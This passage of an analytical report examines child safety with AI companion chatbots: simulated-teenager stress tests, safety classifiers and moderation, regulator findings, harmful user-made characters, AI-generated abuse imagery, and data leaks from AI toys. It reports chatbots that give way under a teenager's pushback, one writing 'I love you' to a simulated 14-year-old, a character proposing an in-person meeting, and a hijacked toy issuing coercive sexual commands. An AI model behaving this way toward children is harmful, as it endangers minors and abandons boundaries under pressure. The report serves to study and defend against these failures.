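Four clinicians rated the simulated teenager's realism before the main test. Of 12 ratings for GPT-5.6 Terra, seven were "very realistic" and five "mostly realistic". The clinicians knew that the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked them. The simulator was instructed to push back, whereas many real teenagers would probably just close the app. The results therefore show how pushback affects a chatbot, not how often real teenagers push back.

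In a trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model used as judge, agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions. That figure overstates its reliability, because most of the decisions concerned whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 decisions where both the judge and the clinicians had rated the reply itself, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 out of 1. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55 across all the decisions, so part of the problem is that experts disagree about what a safe reply is. The judge also graded its own conversations, though a competitor's model scored best.

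These weaknesses matter more for the headline rates than for the comparisons between copies. A judge that is too strict raises the rates on both sides of a comparison, so the difference between them may remain. The gap between 43.3% and 24.9% and the rise after pushback are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

The researchers tested the chatbots through the companies' interfaces for programmers, without the filters and memory of the consumer products. They did not test any service sold as a companion. Twenty exchanges is also only an evening's conversation, so even this study provides little evidence about a child who has been confiding in the same character for months.

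### Detecting escalation without alarming words

A filter that searches for offensive language finds nothing if each reply looks harmless. Park and colleagues proposed a program, GAUGE, that measures the probabilities the model gives to a list of emotional words at each step of writing. It averages these over the reply and compares the resulting profile with one learned from dialogues that people had labelled harmful or safe. A reply can score as risky even if none of the listed words appears in it.

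On a standard set of dialogues, GAUGE had a 67% chance of ranking a random harmful dialogue above a random safe one. The chance was 59% for Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, and would be 50% for guessing. GAUGE is therefore an improvement, but it still misranks about one pair in three.

On 299 prompts designed to test safety for children, 6% got past GAUGE, compared with 97% for Llama Guard. But a chatbot ought to refuse all of these prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The test didn't measure false alarms, which matter as much. The method is weak on these because a kind reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the same dark vocabulary as a harmful one. Its word list also lacks the slang and emojis that teenagers use.

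GAUGE also scores one reply at a time, on one small model, so it may detect a bad reply but miss a gradual worsening over many replies. Park and colleagues did not test whether the scores rise over weeks of conversation before a child comes to harm.

OpenAI has tried to address lost warning signs with "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can draw on them in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates, together with new training, improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others.

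OpenAI doesn't give the starting point for the 50% improvement, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The starting point must have been well below the 95% reliability reported the previous autumn, because a rate of 95% cannot rise by half. Unless the models had become much worse in between, the company had found harder conversations to test, and ChatGPT had been failing many of them.

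### An escalation that nobody plans

The comparison with grooming is strongest when it comes to detection. In both cases, checking single messages misses most of what matters. A parent who reads yesterday's messages from a groomer or a companion may find only sympathy. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusional language in chatbot conversations, recommends monitoring the whole course of a conversation because checks on single messages miss so much.

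Grooming tends to move in one direction because a groomer has a goal and keeps testing the child's boundaries. In the SAFE-Teen conversations, by contrast, the teenager tests the boundary, appeals to emotion and tries again after a refusal, and the chatbot gives way. Because the chatbot has no plan, it can also restore a boundary it has given up. In another published conversation, a simulated 14-year-old talked GPT-5.6 Luna into writing "I love you" several times. When the teenager asked a few messages later whether it meant this, the chatbot apologised for blurring the boundary.

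The record of grooming is therefore a poor guide to how far a given companion will go. Offenders have similar aims, but given the same conversation history, one language model can become more dangerous while another becomes more careful. A companion is also easier to fix because it has no intent. When Roblox stops an offender from sending pictures, he moves the child to another app, but a retrained model does not try to get around its training.

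Feeds are the closer parallel. Nobody at YouTube planned the outcome, but rewarding the system for holding attention pushed it in one direction. Training a companion to prolong conversations could do the same, and the companion might then escalate as steadily as if someone had planned it. None of these experiments compared a model before and after such training.

Starting a new chat clears any pattern that built up in the old one, an escape that a groomer's victim doesn't have. Companions sold for their memory weaken this protection by carrying the relationship from one chat into the next. Researchers have also done the least testing of this kind on these products.

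## Can a provider moderate millions of private conversations with a machine?

YouTube and the chat services relied on their users to find much of the harm, and often learned of it late. Most of the disturbing cartoons that researchers identified on YouTube were still online two and a half years after upload, and many groomed children tell nobody. Given this record, AI companions are likely to do worse at detecting harm, because normally only the child reads a companion's replies. The provider therefore has to find the harm itself, with software and any staff it employs.

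### From the child's message to the police

Moderation can begin with the child's message, or prompt. The crudest filter is a blocklist of forbidden words, while a classifier can also catch the same request reworded. The provider can then refuse, show a helpline number or hand the conversation to another model, as the companion service Chai told eSafety it did. Prompt filters miss whatever the child leaves unsaid. In eSafety's survey, 47% of the children who had used an assistant or companion said one had made them feel bad in some way, such as upset or unsafe. Only 10% of those children told the assistant or companion how they felt every time or most times.

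The software can also check the model's reply before displaying it. This catches an unsafe answer to an innocent question, but checking each reply on its own misses one that is harmful only in combination with the fifty replies before it.

Other software looks for warning signs across a conversation or an account and flags them for staff. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among its tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It doesn't help moderate a companion's replies, because the model writes new text each time.

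Human reviewers read flagged exchanges along with the surrounding conversation, so they can distinguish a story about murder from a plan to kill someone. But they see only conversations the software has flagged, and they can misjudge them.

The provider may then warn, suspend or ban the user. OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. When the companion caused the harm, a ban removes the child but doesn't fix the companion.

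The last step is a report to the authorities. American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police. These reports are meant to help police find an offender, so they achieve little when a companion, with no person directing it, has sent sexual messages to a child.

Moderation can fail even after the software has found the right account. OpenAI told the Canadian government that its system had flagged a user's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. Canadian police alleged that eight months later the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*,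 2026).

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for telling the police. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the company as saying it would now refer the same account. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over the lack of a warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). More accurate software would not have changed the outcome, because the people who reviewed the account decided not to refer it.

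### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a companion service handles 10 million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier is very good, catching 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

A hypothetical classifier screens 10 million messages a day, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the rest, which is about 10,000 false alarms. A flagged message therefore has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. At two minutes per message, reviewing each day's flags would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

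Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave reviewers about 1,100 messages to read, while catching the last five harmful messages would hardly change their workload. But a threshold high enough to achieve that rate would also miss more harmful messages.

There are so many false alarms because harmful messages are rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million messages were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,500 true flags and about as many false ones. Grooming is probably rare enough to resemble the first case, but a badly trained companion could be closer to the second. Its provider would then find the failures more easily, though there would be many more of them.

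Amazon has experienced something close to the first case. In 2025 it scanned public web data for known child sexual abuse material before using the data to train AI models, and its software reported 1,098,047 possible instances to NCMEC. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) stated that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, or one in 251, and that it had retracted the rest. Matching files in training data is a different task from judging conversations, but the episode shows how many unconfirmed reports a company can send when it reports before reviewing. Amazon now has people check such detections before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

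### Scoring the whole conversation

A provider can avoid most false alarms by judging conversations instead of messages. Suppose the 10 million messages make up 500,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and the 100 harmful messages are in 20 of those conversations, five in each. The provider has staff review a conversation only when the classifier has flagged at least two of its messages.

If false alarms occur at random, about 94 harmless conversations will contain two or more. All 20 harmful conversations will almost certainly contain at least two flagged messages, since the classifier would have to miss at least four of the five harmful messages in a conversation to leave it with fewer. Staff then read 114 conversations, about one in six of them harmful, instead of more than 10,000 messages.

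The improvement depends on harmful messages clustering within conversations and false alarms being spread out. If each of the 100 harmful messages were in a different conversation, the rule would find about two of them, so a provider still needs a separate alarm for any single message that is dangerous enough on its own. The assumption about false alarms is doubtful on a service for role-play, because a teenager writing a vampire story mentions blood in message after message and might set off the classifier every time.

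Roblox's detection tool, Sentinel, applies the same idea to chat between users. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures whether the message is closer to ordinary chat from users with clean records or to excerpts from conversations where moderators confirmed that someone had endangered a child. Roblox (2025) gives "Where are you from?" as an example of a question that resembles the second group. Sentinel raises a flag only when such messages form a continued pattern.

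Sentinel measures skewness, or how lopsided a user's message scores are, because an average would hide an offender who mixes a few bad messages with hundreds of friendly ones. If one user's 100 messages all score close to 0.03, and another user has 97 messages that score 0 and three that score 1, both users average about 0.03. Only the second has a few scores far above the rest, and Sentinel is built to pick out that user.

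A companion's provider would have to adapt this method. Once a conversation with a 13-year-old has become romantic, most of the companion's replies may be harmful. The scores are then no longer lopsided, and a plain average would be the better warning. The provider would also need its own collection of confirmed examples, because a groomer asking for photographs writes differently from a chatbot encouraging a diet. Roblox needed only about 13,000 harmful examples, so even a small company may be able to build such a collection.

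### What Roblox reports, and how well

Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said in April 2026 that the company's algorithms had flagged 75% of what it reports to NCMEC without any user complaint, according to S&P Global's *Roblox pushes lawmakers to coordinate child safety across platforms* (2026). That is a large change from relying on children to report problems. But the figure covers only the cases Roblox found, so it doesn't show how many it missed. If Roblox reported 100 cases and its software had flagged 75 of them, the share would be 75% whether the platform had 110 cases or 1,000. The share would also rise if children reported less.

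Sentinel probably accounts for little of that 75%. It helped Roblox make about 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025, and the company made 65,381 over the whole year. Even if Sentinel's output had doubled in the second half, it would have contributed to fewer than 6% of the year's reports. Roblox also said that its proactive approach accounted for 35% of the cases it detected in the first half of the year. It doesn't explain what it counted as a case, so the two percentages don't show a rise from 35% to 75%.

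A report also has to be usable. Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out in a letter to NCMEC that American law does not specify what a report to it must contain. In April 2026 he opened an inquiry into eight companies after NCMEC criticised their reports. NCMEC complained that Roblox had failed to identify the child victims in reports about chats, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC also said that Roblox had reported very few cases of sadistic exploitation, in which groups push children into hurting themselves, compared with the number the public had reported on the platform.

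Some of the other companies did worse. More than 90% of the reports from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were initially unusable because they contained too little information about the user. The company later resubmitted them with more. Companion providers could have the same problem if they let people sign up with hardly any personal details, because they would then have little to tell the police.

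Roblox (2026) denied that its reports had significant quality problems. It argued that NCMEC had given it only counts of public complaints, without the usernames needed to investigate them. It also noted that when an offender on Roblox merely suggests moving to another app, the company would probably have nothing to report. That is a fair explanation for part of the gap, because grooming splits the evidence between services.

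A month later, Roblox (2026) wrote in a second letter that it had gone through old reports with NCMEC and found some that named bystanders in a chat as victims. It had also raised its threshold for reporting, to reduce the "noise" of reports that police couldn't act on. That should help investigators, but if the new threshold is too high, some real cases won't reach them. In August, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports.

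That month, Hawley and Durbin asked Roblox what share it had banned, and what share a human had investigated, of the accounts that people had reported for sexual exploitation of minors. They also asked how much the company spends on safety. Outsiders would learn more about Roblox's moderation from the answers than from the 75% figure, because an algorithm can start a case that nobody then investigates properly.

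### Four companion services

In October 2025 eSafety required four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September. Chub AI withdrew from Australia rather than remain subject to the regulator's oversight. The staff figures in the table are for the end of September. The report figures cover reports worldwide, from users or other outsiders, that each company confirmed as breaches of its rules.

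| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not covered by its rules | 0 |
| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports of self-harm material | 642 | 28 | Not covered by its rules | 2 |

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. Nomi had seven employees in total and told eSafety that they spent time on safety but that nobody was assigned to it.

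The company with the most confirmed reports also had the most users and the most people to confirm reports, so the table doesn't rank the companies by danger. Nomi's zero for pornography is especially uninformative, because users who went there for sexual role-play had no reason to complain about it. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, who are outside experts in harmful content. Outsiders may be able to see published drawings and characters, but they can't see what a companion says to a child in a private chat. eSafety doesn't separate reports about private chats from other reports.

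Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. That is about 540,000 for each member of its safety staff and 1.25 million for each moderator. Its 16 moderators could handle its 5,333 confirmed reports, which come to 58 a day, but not the flags in the invented example, which needed 42 reviewers. Character.AI probably also handles more than the example's 10 million messages a day. It would reach that number if one in twenty of its monthly users chatted on a given day and sent ten messages each.

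Chai claimed 2 million daily users in 2025, with an average session of 90 minutes. If each user had one session a day, they would spend 3 million hours a day talking to its characters. Its 6.5 safety staff, working eight-hour days, could work 52 hours. These figures come from an announcement meant to attract engineers and may be inflated, but even a tenth of that use would be far more than the team could sample in any depth.

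Roblox had more than 111 million daily users in 2025 and says thousands of human experts work on safety there. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, Roblox has one expert for about every 55,000 daily users, compared with one safety employee for more than 300,000 at Chai. The forecast that companions would do worse was therefore correct about staffing at these services. None of the figures measures the time between a harmful reply and its discovery, so it is unknown whether the companion services also found harm later.

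Small teams mattered more because the software did not check everything. Character.AI reported checking the output of every model it used to write text or make images. Chub AI did not check outputs and instead chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Chai left one model's output unchecked because the outside partner running that model checked only the prompts.

Nomi did not check for newly created child sexual exploitation material on half of its models. eSafety's text and chart give conflicting figures for the other checks. The share of models without a check is either 17% or 83% for self-harm, and either 33% or 67% for pornography. Either the text or the chart appears to have swapped the checked and unchecked shares. These percentages are based on models rather than conversations, so a model that handles most of the chats counts as much as one that occasionally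 generates an image. Nomi's main proprietary model was among those without a check for pornography.

A company that runs checks may still not know how well they work. eSafety asked for each tool's error rate, which it defined as the share of all predictions that are wrong. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had once recorded them for some tools but had stopped. Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said that its methods did not produce an error rate and that it used other measures, including precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful items that the tool catches).

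Character.AI had a point, because an error rate can be misleading when harm is rare. The hypothetical classifier makes about 10,000 mistakes in 10 million messages, an error rate of 0.1%. A program that never flagged anything would miss all 100 harmful messages, but its error rate would be only 0.001%. Precision and recall would distinguish the two, but eSafety published no values for either.

The later steps also had gaps. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child sexual exploitation material, a penalty eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai said that it reported such material to NCMEC or the police. Character.AI reported known material found in prompts but not new material. eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in prompts, although Chai claimed elsewhere in its answers that its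 replacement model provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety did not test the companies' answers, so the actual safeguards could be weaker than the companies described.

### Stopping a reply before the child reads it

Unlike any earlier platform, the provider of an AI companion controls the speaker, so it can discard an unsafe reply and have the model write a better one.

The 10,000 false alarms in the example overwhelmed the reviewers because a person had to read each one. If software replaces the flagged replies instead, a false alarm causes a short delay and uses a little computing, and no employee sees the conversation. The provider could then use a much more sensitive classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, the model would have to rewrite them, which a child might not notice.

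Rewriting still causes problems when the filter often gets in the way. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told users in a note that he wanted to make the filter "less overbearing". He told CNN, as an example, that the filter might censor a mention of blood in vampire fiction. Character.AI makes money from people who enjoy its stories, so every such interruption gives it a reason to relax the filter. In a serious conversation, a child who describes cutting and gets a bland change of subject may conclude that the topic is forbidden and stop talking about it.

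Checking replies with software does not remove the need for people. The software may miss the same indirect hints of suicide that the model missed, and a safe reply does not bring help to a child in immediate danger. But blocking the reply does prevent most of the harm from sexual role-play, which accounted for much of what testers obtained from companions. The gaps that eSafety found in output checks are therefore harder to excuse than the small teams, because these companies could run software to check every reply but could not hire enough people to read every conversation.

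### Who reads the conversations

Moderation requires access to what children write, and children tell companions things they may have told nobody else. Roblox openly accepts this loss of privacy and leaves private chats unencrypted so that it can monitor them, Newsday reported. Companion providers can't cite users' privacy as a reason to moderate less while they use the same conversations to improve their products. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they used chat histories to fine-tune their models.

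An automatic check that discards a bad reply and keeps no record adds little to that intrusion, but human review adds more. In the invented example, judging single messages would have strangers read about 10,000 harmless messages a day to find 95 harmful ones. Judging whole conversations would reduce the number of harmless messages read to about 2,200, but strangers would read an entire conversation from each of 94 children whose conversations were harmless. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information and are bound by confidentiality rules. Those rules protect teenagers from gossip but not from feeling watched, and some teenagers may stop confiding in anyone as a result.

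The harm can be greater when a provider alerts someone else. OpenAI argued after Tumbler Ridge that reporting too many people to the police could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup. The argument is sound, though it was convenient for a company that had just failed to report an account its own employees reportedly wanted to report. A false alarm could bring police to the home of a 15-year-old who was writing a crime story. An alert to parents could reveal that their son is gay, or warn an abusive father that his daughter has been talking about him. OpenAI doesn't give parents access to the conversations and says its alerts include only what parents need to keep their child safe.

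The "safety summaries" that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another are a similar compromise, since a short note that expires reveals less than a permanent record. OpenAI rated more than 4,000 of them, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a summary wrongly records that a teenager has talked about suicide, ChatGPT may treat harmless questions as warning signs until the summary expires, and the teenager may never find out why.

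## How do ill-intentioned adults matter when the other party is a machine?

Makers of counterfeit cartoons used YouTube's open uploads, and groomers used Roblox's open chat. A companion with one fixed persona offers adults neither, but many companion services open other features to users, usually character creation and the galleries and feeds where users find one another's characters. If the older record is a guide, adults who mean harm will use whatever a service leaves open.

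Ill-intentioned adults might publish characters that minors find, or use a service to produce sexual material about children. They might also use AI tools to groom or extort children they meet elsewhere, or gain access to conversations a company has stored.

### Characters written by strangers

*Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025) examined five services that host user-made characters, including Character.AI and Chub AI. The researchers' employer, Graphika, which studies online networks, says it found more than 10,000 chatbots that presented as sexualised minors or engaged in harmful role-play. CyberScoop describes the finding more narrowly, as at least 10,000 characters openly advertised as sexualised minors.

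Either way, the number counts characters, and many of them may have had no audience. It is also weak evidence about minors, because a character that portrays a sexualised child probably appeals mainly to adults. Graphika's smaller groups are more relevant to minors, since they include characters that encourage anorexia or self-harm. Online communities devoted to anorexia or self-harm were early users of these chatbots and treated some of them as "self-harm buddies". Teenagers take part in these communities too, so some of the people who created the characters are probably unwell teenagers rather than predatory adults.

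A groomer also has less to gain from writing a companion character than from chatting on Roblox. The character's author normally can't see its conversations, so he gets no photographs and no way to contact the child. We should therefore expect fewer predatory authors than we might infer from the Roblox cases, even where harmful characters are common.

In October 2025, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* described a Character.AI character based on the late sex offender. Other characters the reporter tested implied that they were real people, and one suggested meeting in person, according to the Bureau.

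A month earlier, ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, had tested Character.AI using children's accounts and recorded a harmful interaction about every five minutes. That rate includes violence, racism and bad mental health advice as well as sexual approaches. Many of the characters imitated celebrities or fictional figures, so a child could come across one by searching for a favourite name, as with the counterfeit cartoons. Character.AI replied, according to Futurism, that such testing does not mirror typical use. The test showed that a child's account could open the characters, though the company may be right about how often children have these conversations.

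Character.AI says it moderates characters proactively and in response to reports. But Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* reports that the company removed an Epstein character and a simulation of the Sandy Hook school shooting only after the paper asked about them. Removing a character also doesn't stop other users from writing new ones. Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reports that after the company stopped minors from chatting freely, their accounts could still open user-made scenes set on Epstein's island and generate images from them.

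Still, characters are easier to moderate than conversations, because removing a published character protects every later visitor, as removing a video does.

### Banning shared characters or hiding the bad ones

Nomi told eSafety that its users could not share characters with one another. Chai's users could, but Chai said it removed a character from its public discovery feed and default search when its classifiers flagged the character as inappropriate for children.

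Nomi's rule works even against a character that no classifier would recognise as harmful. Graphika found that people also develop and share characters in outside communities, but to use one, a child would have to find a description there and rebuild the character. Under the rule, users lose the variety that other users' characters provide, and the company loses a free supply of characters.

Chai's approach keeps the variety but depends on the classifier. Suppose a service has 1,000 equally popular harmful characters and its classifier hides 950 of them. If half of the users who would have chosen a hidden character move to one of the remaining 50, exposure falls by less than half, even though the classifier caught 95% of the characters. A feed that promotes whatever holds attention could cause this kind of shift. A character hidden from default search may also remain available to anyone with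 a link.

Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025, but when those users searched for some companions, they got a message suggesting they use a VPN, a tool that can hide a user's location.

At a small provider, the owners may be the only people who check characters. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he and his wife read the flagged content themselves. He had raised the app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16 and later tightened the rules for new characters. Fancsiki said that providers who care only about money "drop all guardrails", but he also argued that stronger age checks would drive users away. A provider that expects to lose users over strict checks has a reason to leave character creation open to anyone.

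### Sexual material about children

A ban on sharing doesn't stop an adult from making sexual text or images for himself. Nomi, the service that best protected minors from strangers' characters, blocked keywords and descriptions to prevent characters that presented as minors, and it did not let users upload pictures to copy a person's likeness. But half of its models had no check for newly created child sexual exploitation material.

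The best evidence on such material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and has them removed. In *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025), the IWF reported the first AI-generated abuse images it had connected to chatbots. It had confirmed 17 cases on one website, which looked harmless to ordinary visitors. Nearly all the images were in the least severe of the three categories in British law, and most showed girls who appeared to be 11 to 13.

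The site displayed these images in its gallery of characters and behind the chat window. The law did not allow the analysts to test whether the chatbots had generated them. The analysts also found companions modelled as children that invited users to act out abuse. They later found images of confirmed victims on other chatbot pages, so some of this material involves real children.

The 17 cases are a tiny part of the 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse that the IWF identified in 2025. That total was 14% higher than the year before but still a small share of everything reported to the IWF, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

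Within this modest rise, the number of videos went from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, but the way the IWF counts may also explain some of the fall. Its analysts record an image as AI-generated only when the source or the file's data shows that it is, because they can often no longer tell by looking. As the images become more realistic, analysts may count more of them as photographs.

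Sexual text about children is missing from these figures because the IWF's remit covers images. Only the providers could count how much of this text users write with a companion in private, and none has published a figure.

It is also uncertain how much this material increases child abuse by adults. The IWF argues that simulated abuse reinforces sexual interest in children and may make offenders more likely to abuse a child in person. That is plausible and a good reason for caution, but the IWF's counts can't show that it is true.

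### AI tools used against real children

An offender can use AI against a child who has never talked to an AI companion. Girls have reported to the IWF that extortionists used AI to alter their pictures so that they appeared naked. The girls were terrified that their parents or friends would see the images. In at least two other cases, young people reported realistic sexual videos made using their likeness.

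Tools that can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image weaken a protection that worked on children's platforms. Roblox's ban on sending images helped because an adult who wanted a sexual picture for blackmail usually had to persuade the child to send it. An extortionist with these tools can skip the trust-building that grooming normally involves.

The largest figure is from a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the anti-exploitation network ECPAT, cited by the IWF. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) in the past year. In some of these countries, the rate was 1 child in 25. The total is presumably scaled up from a sample, and it includes fakes made by classmates as well as by adult strangers. It doesn't show how many of the children then faced blackmail.

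Nobody has counted how often offenders use chatbots to help with grooming. The IWF's analysts found offenders discussing how they had obtained technical help from mainstream chatbots by hiding its purpose. A prompt filter is unlikely to catch these requests, because without the stated purpose they are ordinary questions about software. The IWF also reports that some services that combine simulated children with image generation have given users guidance on grooming.

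The IWF found that users of dark web forums were mostly unwilling to use Grok to make abuse images, because they thought using a major public service would likely get them identified and arrested. Records and identifiable accounts can therefore deter offenders, though some will move to tools that run on their own computers, where no provider can see what they do.

### Children's conversations left open to outsiders

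A leaked conversation with a companion can reveal more than a leaked name and address. UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* mentions a study in which children were more open about their mental health with a friendly-looking robot than with an adult. SickKids warns that a simulated relationship can feel confidential and so encourage children to share sensitive information.

The clearest cases involve AI toys. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026), Thacker describes how he and a colleague checked a toy made by Bondu and found that anyone with a Google account could open the company's internal control panel. The panel contained children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and almost every conversation with the toy. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports about 50,000 conversations.

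In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two American senators told another toymaker, Miko, that their staff had found its robots' spoken replies to children publicly available for download. According to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, the files often included names and details of the conversations, and the company then took them down.

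The largest exposure became public that October. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge in which a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, accessed the records of Eiliko, a robot sold as a companion.

| Toy | What outsiders could read | What outsiders could change | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondu | About 50,000 conversations and the children's profiles | The toy's built-in software | None found in the company's access logs |
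| Miko | The toy's side of thousands of conversations, perhaps tens of thousands | Nothing reported | None reported |
| Eiliko | 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles | The toy's memory and replies | None reported; the company did not answer questions |

Adults use Eiliko too, so many of the 13 million conversations are not with children. But Azdoufal could search all of them, and a search for "suicide" returned passages from users who had asked about death. A groomer normally has to talk to many children to find one who is lonely or unhappy, and a searchable archive could spare him much of that work. Energize Lab also kept photographs of children at publicly accessible addresses, and such photographs can be used for the extortion that the IWF describes.

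When a reporter asked the toy whether it shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the transcript within minutes.

No one is known to have used any of these leaks to harm a child. Bondu took its control panel offline ten minutes after receiving the researchers' report and found no other unauthorised visitors. This is reassuring, but it covers only one company and relies on that company's own check. Good security against outsiders also would not protect children from a company's employees. Everyone at Bondu shared the customer support work, so the whole team had access to what children told their toys.

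### A conversation without an adult

This is a reason to prefer companions to open chat, provided the companion has one fixed persona and well-protected records. Such a companion is not an adult planning to abuse a child, can't travel to the child's home, and won't threaten to send a picture to the child's classmates. A child who talks to it instead of to strangers in a game is probably less likely to meet an abuser.

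Eiliko is a counterexample, because an outsider could take control of the toy. With The Verge's agreement, Azdoufal altered the memory of the reporter's robot, which then told her that her parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, such as its warning against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said an attacker could change every Eiliko at once. A real attacker would be in the conversation, using a voice the child already trusted.

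The lack of a physical meeting also protects children less than it seems to. When a Character.AI character suggested meeting in person, a child who believed it might have set out alone, even though nobody would have been waiting. eSafety accepts that the risks "do not happen in person" but argues that they can sometimes be higher, because companions feel intimate and blur ordinary boundaries. Nobody has compared injury rates between children who use companions and children who chat with strangers, so this remains a judgement.

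Adults can also affect a companion's replies without targeting children. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi trained their models on conversations from across their user base, and the IWF warns that chatbots shaped by earlier users may steer new users towards sex. Character.AI and Chai said they screened this training data for pornography, abuse and self-harm. Nomi mentioned screening only for child sexual exploitation and self-harm, so adults' sexual role-play with their companions could influence the replies to a child who had lied about their age.

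## What can a companion do to a child that a feed or a stranger could not?

The older platforms are least useful for predicting emotional dependence. A feed can be hard to put down, but it doesn't reply to the child. A groomer does reply, and a child may come to love him, but he has to sleep and often writes to other children too. A companion replies immediately, at any hour and for as long as the child keeps writing. It also draws on what the child said before and tends to agree.

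### How attachment could build

A child learns to associate a companion with relief when it answers quickly. A child who is upset at two in the morning can get a kind reply from it within seconds, while a friend may not answer until breakfast. If this happens often, the child may start turning to the companion first, which gives friends fewer chances to help. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, found a similar sequence, in which participants expressed dependence after they had disclosed their problems and received support.

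A companion remembers earlier conversations, so it shares a history with the child. It can mention last week's quarrel with a sister, whereas any replacement, human or machine, would start out knowing nothing about the child.

A companion that agrees with a child spares them the harder parts of friendship. Friends get annoyed, want to talk about themselves and sometimes expect an apology. A child who spends most evenings with a companion gets less practice dealing with this, and may find friends disappointing by comparison.

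A companion never gets tired, so only the child ends the conversation. This is one of the things teenagers like about AI, which "never gets bored with you", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how much the style of a chatbot's replies matters to minors. In the experiment, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 read two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. The chatbots gave similar advice, but the first wrote that it cared and would always be there, while the second mentioned that AI has no feelings. Of the children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the first chatbot, 14% preferred the second, and the rest liked both equally. They felt closer to the first (3.6 against 2.8 on a five-point scale) but did not find it significantly more helpful.

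Children who preferred the affectionate chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. The children only read the conversations, so the result is about first impressions, not dependence. The plainer chatbot was also stiffer, and children might have liked a warm chatbot that was honest about being a machine just as much as the affectionate one.

Subscriptions can strengthen all of this because they let a company profit from a user's attachment. A user who can't bear to lose a companion will renew, so a company that keeps whichever version of the companion brings more renewals may end up with the one that encourages more attachment.

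### What teenagers write about relying on a companion

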